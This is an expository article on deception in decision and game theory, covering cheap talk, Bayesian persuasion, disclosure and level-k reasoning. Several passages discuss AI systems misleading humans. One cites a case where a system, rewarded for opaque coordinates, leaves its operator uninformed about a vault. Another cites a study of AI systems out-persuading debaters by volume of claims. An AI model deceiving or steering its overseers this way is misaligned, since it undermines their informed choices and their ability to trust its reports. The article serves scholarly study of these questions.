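# Deception by more capable opponents, and how an agent can guard its information

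## What it means to deceive a decision-maker

In decision theory and game theory, deception is a way of changing what an agent does by changing what it believes. An agent's choices depend on its beliefs about which options exist, what it would gain from each, how likely each outcome is and what other agents will do. It forms these beliefs from its information environment, which is all the channels through which it learns about such things, including its own observations, records, advisers and the behaviour of rivals. Another agent with some influence over those channels can sometimes benefit by distorting the beliefs. The agent that benefits is the deceiver, and the agent whose beliefs it distorts is the target. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied such cases, but they use "lie", "deceive" and "manipulate" in slightly different ways.

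### Expected utility and the inputs a deceiver can distort

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty. For each option, the agent multiplies the payoff of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The sum is the option's expected utility, and the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose a target can choose a safe option with a certain payoff of 40, or a risky option with a payoff of 100 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The risky option has an expected utility of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the target chooses the safe one.

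A deceiver now joins the example and earns a commission of 5 whenever the target takes the risky option. The deceiver cannot change the odds or the prize, but it can try to change the target's beliefs about them in several ways.

| What the deceiver distorts | What the target comes to believe | How the risky option compares | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | The risky option succeeds half the time | 50 against 40 | 20 |
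| Payoff of the risky option | The prize is 250 | 50 against 40 | 20 |
| Payoff of the safe option | The safe option pays only 10 | 20 against 10 | 20 |
| List of options | The safe option is gone, and the alternative is to do nothing | 20 against 0 | 20 |
| Beliefs about another player | The prize depends on a partner who delivers half the time (in truth, one time in five) | 50 against 40 | 20 |

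The loss is the same in every row because the false belief only affects which option the target takes. The outcome still depends on the true odds and payoffs, under which the target has given up 40 for something worth 20. In the row where the safe option disappears, the target's beliefs about the risky option are all correct.

The size of a false belief is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. The target switches if it believes the probability of success is above 0.4 or the prize is above 200. A deceiver who raises the estimated probability from 0.2 to 0.39 nearly doubles it but gains nothing, because the target doesn't switch. If the true probability were 0.39, a slight overestimate would be enough to make the target switch, but switching would lower its expected payoff by only 1.

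A target can use Bayes's rule to assess a claim instead of taking it at face value. The rule gives the claim's probability after a piece of evidence (the posterior) from its probability before (the prior). The target multiplies the prior by how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, then divides by how likely the evidence was overall. Suppose the target gives the risky option a 0.2 probability of success, and the deceiver hands over a favourable report on it. If the target believes that such reports precede 80 per cent of successes and 20 per cent of failures, its posterior is (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5, and it takes the risky option. But if the deceiver writes a favourable report every time, the report is as likely before a failure as before a success, and the correct posterior is still 0.2. The target applied the rule correctly but was wrong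 about how often the deceiver writes favourable reports.

### Games, strategies and equilibrium

Being wrong about the source means being wrong about how another agent behaves, which is a subject of game theory. A game is any situation in which a player's payoff can depend on what other players do. A strategy specifies what a player will do for everything it might observe. Strategies are in equilibrium when no player could do better by changing only its own. When some players know things that others don't, economists usually also require players' beliefs to follow from the strategies by Bayes's rule wherever the rule applies. In such an equilibrium, no player is wrong about another's strategy.

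Deception is possible even then. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) shows this with a war game adapted from older work on signalling. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the defender knows which. It either defends or retreats. An attacker sees that move and then attacks or holds back, earning 1 for attacking a weak defender or sparing a strong one and 0 otherwise. The defender earns 2 for escaping attack, plus 1 for making the move that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). In one equilibrium, the defender always defends, and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak defender gets 2 by defending, but would get only 1 by retreating because it would be attacked. Since both types defend, the attacker learns nothing from seeing a defence. It still believes the defender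 is strong with probability 0.9, so it holds back. One time in ten, it misses a victory because a weak defender behaved like a strong one.

The choice between 40 and 100 can also take this form. Suppose the deceiver knows in advance whether the risky option will pay, and issues a favourable report before every success and before one failure in four. The target knows this. (*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) describes a setting, due to Kristóf Madarász, in which the risk of an audit and a penalty limits a sender to occasional false reports.) After a favourable report, the probability of success is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.5. The gullible target arrived at the same figure earlier, but here it is correct, and the risky option is worth 50 on average. Favourable reports arrive 40 per cent of the time, so the target averages 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 40 = 44. It would average 40 without any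 reports and 52 with a truthful source. The shortfall of 8 from the truthful case comes from the one case in five in which a false report leads the target to take the risky option and get nothing instead of 40.

So a target can arrive at the same belief, 0.5, either because it misjudged its source or because it judged the source correctly but still knows less than the source does. Only the target that misjudged its source does worse than if it had ignored the report.

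### Lying, deceiving, manipulating and persuading

Authors disagree about whether the false report still counts as deception when the target has allowed for it. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* questions this with the example of predators that copy their prey's mating signal. Once the prey have adjusted to the predators, the signal no longer moves their beliefs in the wrong direction, and some authors accept that it has stopped being deceptive. Under Sobel's definitions, the false report still counts as deception.

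Under those definitions, a message is a lie if it has an accepted meaning and the sender believes that meaning to be false. The audience does not come into it. A message is deceptive if the sender had another message available that would have left the audience with beliefs closer to the truth. And it is damaging if another message would have led the audience to a choice that was better for the audience. "Closer to the truth" has an exact sense. Write μ(m) for the audience's beliefs after message m. Then m is deceptive if there is another message n, one that leaves the truth some probability, such that

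μ(m) = p · μ(n) + (1 − p) · ρ,

where p is less than 1 and ρ is some set of beliefs that gives the truth no probability at all. Before a failure, an honest report would make the target certain of failure. The false report leaves it at 0.5, which is half the honest belief and half a mistaken certainty of success, so p is 0.5 and the report is deceptive. It is also a lie, if its accepted meaning is that the option will succeed, and it does damage. All this happens within an arrangement that the target understands and, on balance, profits from.

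Lies, deception and damage often occur separately. Sobel gives the example of reference letters that overstate a candidate's abilities. If every reader discounts them correctly, the letters contain lies but deceive nobody. A deceiver can also mislead without lying. For example, it may have proof that the risky option will fail but mention only a minor fault, which lowers the target's estimate of the option's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.1. The statement is true and makes the target's belief more accurate, but the deceiver has still deceived the target because it could have shown the proof. Deception can also be kind, as when a doctor withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis.

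Ward and colleagues start from Thomas Carson's philosophical definition of deception as intentionally causing a false belief that one does not hold oneself. They make it precise in structural causal games, which are diagrams of games with arrows from causes to effects and from observations to decisions. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition if S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes the proposition and it is false, and S does not believe it. They define belief and intention by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. An agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting, so that it would have acted differently had the effect already been in place. The weak defender in the war game meets all the conditions for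 deception.

This behavioural test of belief differs from Sobel's measure, first, when a message changes the target's estimate but not its choice. Suppose a risky option is going to fail, and a deceiver raises the target's estimate of success from 0.2 to 0.39, when silence would have left it at 0.2. By Sobel's measure the message is deceptive, because it moves the target further from the truth. Under the definition by Ward and colleagues, the target holds no false belief and has not been deceived, because it still takes the safe option, as it would if it knew that the risky one would fail. If the message raises the estimate to 0.41, the target switches to the risky option and counts as believing that it will succeed, although it thinks failure more likely. Ward and colleagues concede that treating belief as all-or-nothing may measure deception less precisely than a continuous scale would.

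They also disagree over intent. Sobel speaks informally of deception as deliberate, and he assumes a sender who can foresee how the audience will read its messages, but his formal definition does not depend on why the sender chose one message over another. For Ward and colleagues, the sender's reason is essential. Their examples of innocent misleading are a submarine whose honest message about a minefield reaches another submarine garbled, and a tennis umpire with 99 per cent accurate sight who makes a wrong call in good faith. Neither case shows a difference between the two approaches, because the submarine had no better message to send, and the umpire's mistake cannot arise in Sobel's basic model, which assumes that the sender knows the facts.

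The definitions do disagree about a case in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, the earlier paper by the same three researchers, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022). An AI system knows whether a diamond is still in a vault. It can report this plainly or in coordinates too precise for the human operator to interpret, and its training rewards only the coordinates. It therefore always gives coordinates, and the human has to guess. If the human would have believed a plain report, it would have left them better informed, so the case meets Sobel's test. The 2022 definition also counted it as deception, by side effect. The 2023 definition excludes it because the human's guess was not among the system's reasons for giving coordinates.

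Which definition to prefer depends on the purpose. Assigning blame requires a definition that includes intent, but counting the target's losses does not, because the target is 20 worse off whatever the deceiver's reasons were. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) drops intent for similar reasons, calling a statement deceptive if it tends to move people away from the beliefs they would endorse given all the available relevant information and adequate time to think. Tarsney allows that intent may help with prediction, since a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances than one that does not. That seems right, and it matters for defence because a target that learns to correct for a garbled channel can keep using the same correction, while an agent that wants the target to make a particular choice can look for another way to mislead it.

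Philosophers also disagree about whether lying requires an intent to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* discusses Carson's example of a student who tells a dean that he did not cheat. The student does not expect or want the dean to believe him, but he knows that the dean never punishes without a confession. Carson counts this as a lie. Those who think lying requires an intent to deceive must either deny that the student lied or find some hidden intent to deceive in what he said.

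Manipulation is the loosest of these terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes it from coercion and rational persuasion, and sorts most accounts of it into three families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. Its list of tactics includes exaggerating the advantages of one option, but also nagging and guilt trips, which can work on a target whose beliefs are all true. Tarsney more simply ties deception to what people believe and manipulation to what they choose, again measured against what they would endorse with full information and time. On that reading, the false reports about the risky option both deceive and manipulate, while nagging the target into taking it is only manipulation.

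Honest persuasion changes a choice too. If the risky option really succeeded half the time, and an adviser with a commission showed the target the complete record, the target would switch and be better off by 10. The adviser would have the same motive as the deceiver, but no other message would have brought the target closer to the truth.

### Capability advantages, and why they need a motive

A deceiver is better placed than its target in at least one of four ways, and each is a kind of capability advantage.

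The simplest advantage is private information, as when the deceiver knows whether the risky option will pay off. A deceiver can also have an advantage in computation, even when both sides hold the same documents, if it can work through them and the target has to rely on a summary. A third advantage is depth of modelling, the number of layers of "I think that you think" an agent can represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man bound for Minsk who tells a distrustful acquaintance that he is going to Pinsk. He expects the acquaintance to decide that he really is going to Pinsk and said so in order to be disbelieved. The last advantage is effort spent on one target, as when a deceiver tries out hundreds of messages and keeps the one that moves this target most. Tarsney argues that rough parity of ability among humans limits how much anyone can gain by subtle means, so taking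 someone's life savings usually requires outright falsehoods. If the deceiver is much more capable than the target, selected truths might be enough.

None of this harms the target unless the deceiver has a reason to use it. If the better-informed party received a tenth of whatever the target earns instead of the commission of 5, it would get 4 on average if the target takes the safe option and 2 if it takes the risky one, so it would use what it knows in the target's favour. Sobel proves more generally that if both players have the same preferences, no message sent in equilibrium is damaging. If another message would have led the audience to a better choice, the sender would have preferred that choice too and sent that message instead.

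The result is limited, because players with identical preferences can still settle into an equilibrium in which messages carry no information, and a well-meaning adviser can be mistaken. It also requires identical preferences, which is a stronger condition than the absence of hostility. The system guarding the diamond is indifferent to the human's guess, but its reward for coordinates is enough to leave the human uninformed. Deliberate exploitation happens only when the deceiver gains from a choice that is worse for the target, but a target can also lose out when the other party is indifferent.

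A signaller with a motive to deceive but no informational advantage is also unlikely to succeed, at least against a target that reasons well. Sobel notes that, in equilibrium, deception cannot arise when the audience already knows everything the sender knows. In their 2022 framework, Ward and colleagues prove that nobody has an incentive to deceive a target about something the target observes for itself. They also show that if the signaller affects the target's payoff only through the target's own decision, no signalling strategy is better for the target than a truthful one.

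### Whether a better decision theory would help

In the original example, the target's reasoning was sound. It believed that the risky option would succeed half the time, calculated its expected value as 50, and chose it over the option worth 40. Causal, evidential and functional decision theory are rules for choosing that differ in the probabilities they assign to an option's outcomes. All three would have made the same choice here, because the chance of success did not depend on how the target decides, so switching rules would not have prevented the loss of 20.

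A more ambitious way to improve a decision theory, though, is to include the source in the calculation. A target that had realised that nobody with a commission would write an unfavourable report would have stayed at 0.2 and kept its 40. But this requires a correct model of the deceiver, and a deceiver that computes more, or models the target more deeply, may be better at predicting the target than the target is at predicting it. It is therefore an open question whether a better decision theory would remove the weakness, or whether any agent that has to learn from others who know more and want something different will share it.

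## Messages from a better-informed party

How much a target can learn from an adviser with different interests depends on what the adviser is free to say. Economists usually call the adviser the sender and the target the receiver, since the sender may not intend to deceive. In cheap talk, the sender can say anything without penalty. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Bayesian persuasion restricts the sender further, because the sender must choose an investigation before anyone knows the result and then report that result in full. A rational receiver can sometimes learn surprisingly little even from a sender who never lies.

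### Cheap talk

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, set out the standard model of cheap talk, and Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple version in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. In terms of an everyday example, an engineer knows the right budget for a project, and a manager has to set it. Call the right budget θ. It lies somewhere between 0 and 1 (in millions, say), and the manager considers every value in that range equally likely. The engineer sends a message, and the manager then chooses a budget a. He wants a to match θ. She wants it to exceed θ by a fixed amount b, which is her bias. Their payoffs fall with the square of the distance from what each of them wants:

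manager: −(a − θ)²

engineer: −(a − θ − b)²

Both of them know all this, including the size of b, but only the engineer knows θ.

If the manager took every figure at face value, the engineer would do best to report θ + b. A manager who expected this would subtract b, and the engineer would then add another b to compensate. So there is no equilibrium in which she reveals θ exactly.

Vaguer messages can be credible because they don't let the sender exaggerate by a little. Suppose b is 0.1 and the engineer says only whether θ is below or above 0.3. After "below", the manager's best budget is the middle of that range, 0.15, and after "above" it is 0.65. An engineer whose project needs 0.2 wants 0.3, but she can only get 0.15 by telling the truth or 0.65 by lying, and 0.15 is closer to what she wants. If the project needs exactly 0.3, she wants 0.4, halfway between the two budgets, so she is indifferent.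 Above 0.3, she prefers the larger budget and can truthfully say "above".

The same condition fixes the borders when there are more than two messages. At each border θₙ, the budget that the engineer wants, θₙ + b, must lie halfway between the two budgets on offer, and each of those is the midpoint of its own interval. Rearranging gives

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b,

so every interval is wider than the one below it by 4b. The engineer's messages therefore get vaguer towards the top of the range, which is the direction in which she wants to push the manager. With a bias of 0.05, there is room for at most three intervals, with borders at about 0.13 and 0.47. With a bias of 0.1, there is room for two. In a two-interval equilibrium, the lower interval has a width of 1/2 − 2b, which shrinks to nothing when b reaches 1/4. From that point on, the only equilibrium is one that economists call babbling: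 the engineer's message has no connection with θ, and the manager ignores it and sets the budget at 0.5. Yet the two still have a good deal in common, since both want a bigger budget for a project that needs more.

Crawford and Sobel show that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender reports only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and published a corrected proof, so the theorem still holds.

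The engineer's bias hurts her too. When b is 0.1, the manager's average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if he hears nothing and 0 if he knows θ. Her own average loss is about 0.041, but would be only 0.010 if he knew θ and acted on it. She would be better off if she could prove the truth, although on any given day she would like to exaggerate. Babbling is also an equilibrium, however small b is. If the manager ignores her messages, she has no reason to make them informative, and he is right to ignore uninformative messages.

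The limit of 1/4 applies to a single message on a single question. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) shows that letting the two parties talk back and forth at length makes better payoffs possible for biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, or about 0.35. A sender can also be credible about some questions and not others. Wolitzky gives an example, due to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The buyer learns nothing if the seller praises both goods, since she wants to make a sale either way. But she earns the same from either good, so she has no reason to mislead the buyer about which is better. Each good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, as is the value of buying nothing. If the seller names the better good, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the buyer also benefits.

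Working out whether a source is worth listening to can be hard. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium gives the receiver more than it could get by ignoring the messages, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The paper also gives efficient methods for finding the sender's best equilibrium when the receiver has only two actions or the number of possible states is fixed. A target choosing between a safe and a risky option is therefore in an easier position than one choosing among many options. With many options, a deceiver's lead in computation could matter, though the target can still ignore the messages.

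### The prosecutor and the judge

Cheap talk is generally useless when the receiver has only two actions to choose from and the sender wants the same one whatever the truth is, because the sender would always send whichever message worked best. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion* that such a sender can do much better by making a binding commitment about its future behaviour.

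In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad. The prosecutor and the judge both give guilt a prior probability of 0.3. With no evidence, the judge acquits everybody, because innocence is more likely, and she is right 70 per cent of the time.

The prosecutor chooses an investigation, for example by deciding which tests to order and which witnesses to question. The law requires him to report the full outcome, and the judge knows which investigation he chose. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict only the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty. His best choice is a less accurate one, which always gives the result "guilty" for a guilty defendant and gives it for an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the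 result is "guilty" for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees that result, her posterior probability of guilt is 30/60 = 0.5, which is just enough to convict (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she settles a tie in the prosecutor's favour). She convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as he could.

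The prosecutor cannot get more than 60% of defendants convicted. Under Bayes's rule, the judge's posterior probabilities of guilt must average out to her prior of 0.3. She convicts only when her posterior is at least 0.5, so if she convicts a share c of defendants, c × 0.5 cannot exceed 0.3, and c cannot exceed 0.6. The prosecutor reaches this limit if the judge is certain of innocence whenever she acquits and her posterior is exactly 0.5 whenever she convicts.

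The judge is right about the 30 guilty defendants she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits. That makes 70 out of 100, the same as without any investigation, so she gains nothing from the evidence. A perfect investigation would have made her right every time, but the prosecutor would have won only half as many convictions. He has controlled how much anyone finds out, but his report is not deceptive under Sobel's definition, described earlier, because he has no other message available once the result is in.

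Kamenica and Gentzkow call the commitment assumption strong but give cases that come close to it. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the United States Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no weaker form of commitment would give the sender more, so their model sets an upper bound on what he can gain from communication. They find that bringing the two parties' preferences closer together can reduce how much the receiver learns, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's model it allows more informative messages.

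### When the judge is wrong about the prosecutor

The upper bound depends on the judge knowing how the prosecutor behaves. Suppose no law requires him to report truthfully, but the judge wrongly believes that he always does. He says "guilty" every time, and she convicts everyone. She is right only about the 30 defendants in 100 who are guilty, which is 40 fewer correct verdicts than if she had ignored him.

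| What the prosecutor does | What the judge believes he does | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers no evidence | Offers no evidence | 0 | 70 |
| Always reports the truth | Always reports the truth | 30 | 100 |
| Runs his best investigation | Runs that investigation | 60 | 70 |
| Always says "guilty" | Always says "guilty" | 0 | 70 |
| Always says "guilty" | Always reports the truth | 100 | 30 |
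| Always reports the truth | Always reports the opposite | 70 | 0 |

The judge gets at least 70 verdicts right when her belief about the prosecutor is correct. Too much suspicion can be as damaging as too much trust. In the last row, she reverses every honest report and gets every verdict wrong. Smaller errors do proportionally less damage. If she believes that the investigation wrongly points to 3/7 of innocent defendants but the true figure is 3/5, she convicts 72 people and gets 58 verdicts right in total.

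The reason for the floor at 70 is quite general. A receiver who knows the sender's strategy could always ignore the message and take the action that looked best beforehand. If it does something else after a particular message, that is because the other action has a higher expected utility given the message. Writing P(m) for the probability of message m and u(a) for the payoff of action a,

Σ P(m) · maxₐ E[u(a) | m] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a)].

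The left side is what the receiver gets on average by choosing its best response to each message, and the right side is the most it could expect from a single action chosen in advance. In the earlier example, the target allowed for its adviser's occasional false reports, and it averaged 44 with the reports and 40 without the reports.

The inequality holds on average, so individual decisions can still be wrong, as they are for the 30 innocent people whom the judge convicts after the prosecutor's best investigation. It also covers only a single decision in which nobody else reacts to what the receiver knows. In games with several players, becoming better informed can leave a player worse off, because others may change their behaviour in response. Within those limits, a deceiver can lower a rational target's expected payoff only if the target is wrong about how the deceiver chooses its messages.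 Kamenica (2019), in a review of work on Bayesian persuasion, focuses throughout on receivers who understand how the information came about and respond to it rationally. Such theory describes precisely what a sender can do to a receiver who has the right model of the sender, but it doesn't explain how the receiver would get that model.

Experience would sometimes help the judge detect false reports. If the prosecutor were truthful, five "guilty" reports in a row would have a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent, so a judge who kept count would soon become suspicious. A prosecutor who reported "guilty" only 30 per cent of the time, as an honest one would, would gain no extra convictions. But this check works only if the judge already knows what share of defendants are guilty and sees enough cases before the false reports have done their damage.

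### Evidence that a sender can withhold but not fake

Verifiable disclosure falls between free speech and compulsory reporting. In work that began with Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, the sender has proof of what it knows and may show it or keep quiet. Keeping quiet does not mislead a buyer who knows that the proof exists.

Suppose a seller has an item worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, each equally likely, and holds a certificate of its value. Buyers compete with one another, so they pay what they expect the item to be worth. If all sellers stayed silent, the price would be 50, and those with items worth 75 or 100 would do better to show their certificates. Once they did, the silent sellers' items would be worth 25 on average, so sellers of items worth 50 would show their certificates too. The average would then drop to 12.5, and sellers of items worth 25 would do the same. Only sellers of worthless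 items gain nothing by showing their certificates, so buyers can infer that a silent seller's item is worthless. Economists call this process unravelling, and it leaves buyers fully informed even though no seller cares about informing them.

A buyer who doesn't consider why a seller is silent loses money. If buyers treat silence as uninformative and keep paying 50, sellers of items worth 0 and 25 stay silent and collect the difference. Averaged over all five kinds of item, buyers overpay by 15. Like the judge, they misjudge how the sender behaves, though here the sender has made no false statements.

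Unravelling also stops partway if some sellers have nothing to show. Suppose half of all sellers never had a certificate, and buyers cannot tell which ones. A seller with proof that its item is worth 0 or 25 can now stay silent and pass for one of them. Silent sellers' items are worth about 39 on average, so anyone with proof of 50 or more still shows it. Buyers who know these proportions pay the right price on average, but they can no longer tell a bad item from an undocumented one. A target therefore has to know how likely it is that the sender had evidence to withhold in order to interpret silence correctly.

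Kamenica and Gentzkow also use this reasoning to prove that the outcomes stay the same even if the prosecutor can conceal some or all of a result, as long as whatever he shows is verifiable and the judge knows which investigation he ran. She can treat a gap in his report as bad news for his case.

### True commitments that steer a cautious player

An agent that has no reliable model of its opponent might assume the worst and look for its maximin value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) shows that an opponent can exploit this caution without saying anything untrue.

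In the simplest game, player A moves left or right, and then player B moves. A gets 0 or 2 after going left and 1 or 3 after going right, depending on B's move. A does not know whether B is rational, so it considers only the worst case for each move, 0 for left and 1 for right, and goes right. B then makes the move that is best for B, which gives B 2 and happens to give A 3.

B would have got 3 if A had gone left. So, before A moves, B commits to the reply on the left that gives A 2. The commitment is truthful, and B would have chosen that reply anyway, but now A no longer has to allow for an outcome of 0. A's guaranteed payoff on the left is now 2, which beats the guaranteed 1 on the right, so A goes left. A's guaranteed payoff has risen from 1 to 2, but the payoff it actually receives has fallen from 3 to 2, while B's has risen from 2 to 3.

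The harm comes from what B leaves out. If B had also disclosed its reply on the right, A would have seen a payoff of 3 there and stayed on that side. A would also have been safe if it had known B's payoffs and trusted B to follow them. A's caution still protects it somewhat, because true commitments only remove possibilities, so they cannot push A below the 1 it could guarantee at the start.

The trick fails if the 0 and the 2 change places. The reply B prefers on the left then gives A nothing, so disclosing it makes the left side no more attractive, and A still goes right. Artemov and Prud'homme call an outcome inducible if A would stay on the path to it once B had revealed its own moves along that path. Their example is a game with two moves for each player and sixteen possible endings, which pay A from 0 to 15. Only the endings that pay 10, 11, 14 and 15 are inducible.

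However, B needs to disclose very little to bring about an inducible outcome. If the players alternate, with n moves each and two options per move, the game has 2²ⁿ endings. Artemov and Prud'homme prove that B can bring about any inducible outcome with at most n disclosures, one for each of its own moves on the path. With ten moves each, there are more than a million endings, and ten true statements are enough. Finding the best path is the difficult part for B, because the number of candidates grows exponentially and even checking one takes some work, so an opponent with more computing power has an advantage.

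The theorem applies only to players who reason by worst cases, but Artemov and Prud'homme suspect that the mechanism is more general. A small calculation supports them, at least for their simplest game. Suppose A maximises expected utility and thinks that, on the right, B will choose the reply worth 3 to A with probability p. The right side is then worth 1 + 2p to A. Once B has committed to giving A 2 on the left, A switches to the left whenever p is below 1/2, even though B is in fact certain to choose the reply worth 3 on the right. An agent that maximises expected utility can therefore be manipulated in the same way if its model of B is bad enough, but a correct model would protect it.

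### How people respond to messages in experiments

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003; journal version 2006), Cai and Wang tested the cheap-talk model in the laboratory. The sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely) and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the number, while the sender wanted the action to exceed it by a fixed amount, the bias, which was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4 depending on the session. With a bias of 0.5, the sender should tell the truth, because even the smallest lie would raise the action too far. With a bias of 4, theory predicts babbling, in which messages carry no information, so the receiver should always choose 5.

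As theory broadly predicted, senders conveyed less and receivers relied on them less as the bias grew, and average earnings were close to those in the most informative equilibrium. But people communicated more than theory predicted at every stage. Even with a bias of 4, where theory predicts no relation, the messages were related to the numbers and the actions to the messages. Cai and Wang saw no clear sign of learning in a session of 31 rounds.

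These receivers trusted more than they should have if senders had been babbling, as the theory assumes, but the senders were not babbling. When the bias was 4 and a sender said "5", the true number averaged 3.25. In 44 per cent of cases it was 1, and in 29 per cent it was 5. Under the experiment's payoff formula, a receiver who chose 5 after that message would earn about 70 points on average, whether it believed the message or ignored it. A receiver who knew how much senders typically exaggerated would choose 3 and earn about 80.

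Cai and Wang could sort about 75 per cent of their participants into types. Some senders always told the truth, and some named the action they wanted. Some receivers believed every message, and others subtracted the bias. With a bias of 4, a receiver who believes a lie chooses an action that is 4 too high. A receiver who subtracts the bias from an honest message of "5" or more chooses one that is 4 too low and loses just as much. Cai and Wang suggest that gains and losses from such mismatches roughly cancelled out, which would explain why average earnings were so close to the equilibrium prediction. They also fitted a model in which players have correct beliefs about one another but make random errors in acting on them, and it explained the communication patterns about as well. The results are therefore consistent with receivers misjudging senders but don't prove that they did.

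Minozzi and Woon (2025) report in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* that later experiments have mostly confirmed that communication declines as preferences diverge. But they question whether the narrow sets of messages in most of these experiments are enough to study overcommunication, since people outside the laboratory argue in ordinary language.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied persuasion in ordinary language by senders of very different abilities. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The strongest human group at the start was 56 competitive debaters,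 four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. They shifted agreement by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised donations by an average of 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

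The AI systems' advantage seems to come from speed and volume. They wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. The debaters still trailed by 4.1 points after further coaching, but the gap disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to replies of roughly human length and speed. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for only 75 per cent. These figures are correlations, and the researchers cannot tell whether each claim adds a little persuasion, whether more claims make it more likely that one will be convincing, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

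If people do take it as such a sign, they make the same kind of mistake as the judge who believes every "guilty". A long list of claims supports a stance only if the sender would have had trouble producing one for the opposite stance. The participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Some participants may still have ended up better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with policy stances, which have no answer key, so their results don't show that the AI systems left people worse off on the whole.

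Most of the effect also wore off. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations could no longer be detected after about four and a half months. Sustained influence might therefore require repeated conversations, which Hackenburg and colleagues did not test. One conversation could still be enough for a deceiver who needs the target to make only one choice, such as a donation, before the effect fades.

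## Opponents who model you more deeply than you model them

Some of Cai and Wang's receivers took messages at face value, while others allowed for the sender's bias. Economists describe such differences with level-k models, where k is the number of steps of "I think that you think" that a player takes. A level-0 player plays naively, for example by acting at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player to a level-1 opponent, and so on. As Crawford (2019) points out in *Deceived while Rational?*, every player above level 0 is rational and understands the game. Only its beliefs about the opponent can be wrong, and an opponent who thinks one step further can exploit those mistaken beliefs.

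### Level-k reasoning

Crawford illustrates the levels with a betting experiment by Brocas and colleagues. The state is A, B or C, with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether the state is C, and player 2 learns only whether it is A. Each then bets or passes. If both bet, they receive the amounts below. Otherwise, each receives 10.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 receives | 25 | 5 | 20 |
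| Player 2 receives | 0 | 30 | 5 |

A level-1 player assumes that the other player bets at random. If player 1 learns that the state is not C, it expects an average of 15 from a bet, which is better than 10. If player 2 learns that the state is not A, it expects 17.5. So both are willing to bet. A level-2 player 1 realises that player 2 would never bet in state A, where it would get nothing. So if player 1 learns that the state is not C, it knows a bet can only go ahead in state B, where it would get just 5, and it passes. A level-3 player 2 realises that a level-2 player 1 bets only in state C, where player 2 gets 5, so it never bets.

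Suppose a level-1 player 2 faces a level-2 player 1. The bet goes ahead only in state C, where player 2 gets 5 instead of the 10 it could have had by passing. Player 2 knows the odds and the payoffs but doesn't consider what player 1's willingness to bet reveals. Nobody bets in the equilibrium that Crawford considers sensible, but about half of the participants did. Brocas and colleagues found groups whose choices matched levels 1, 2 and 3, and another group whose choices matched none of them.

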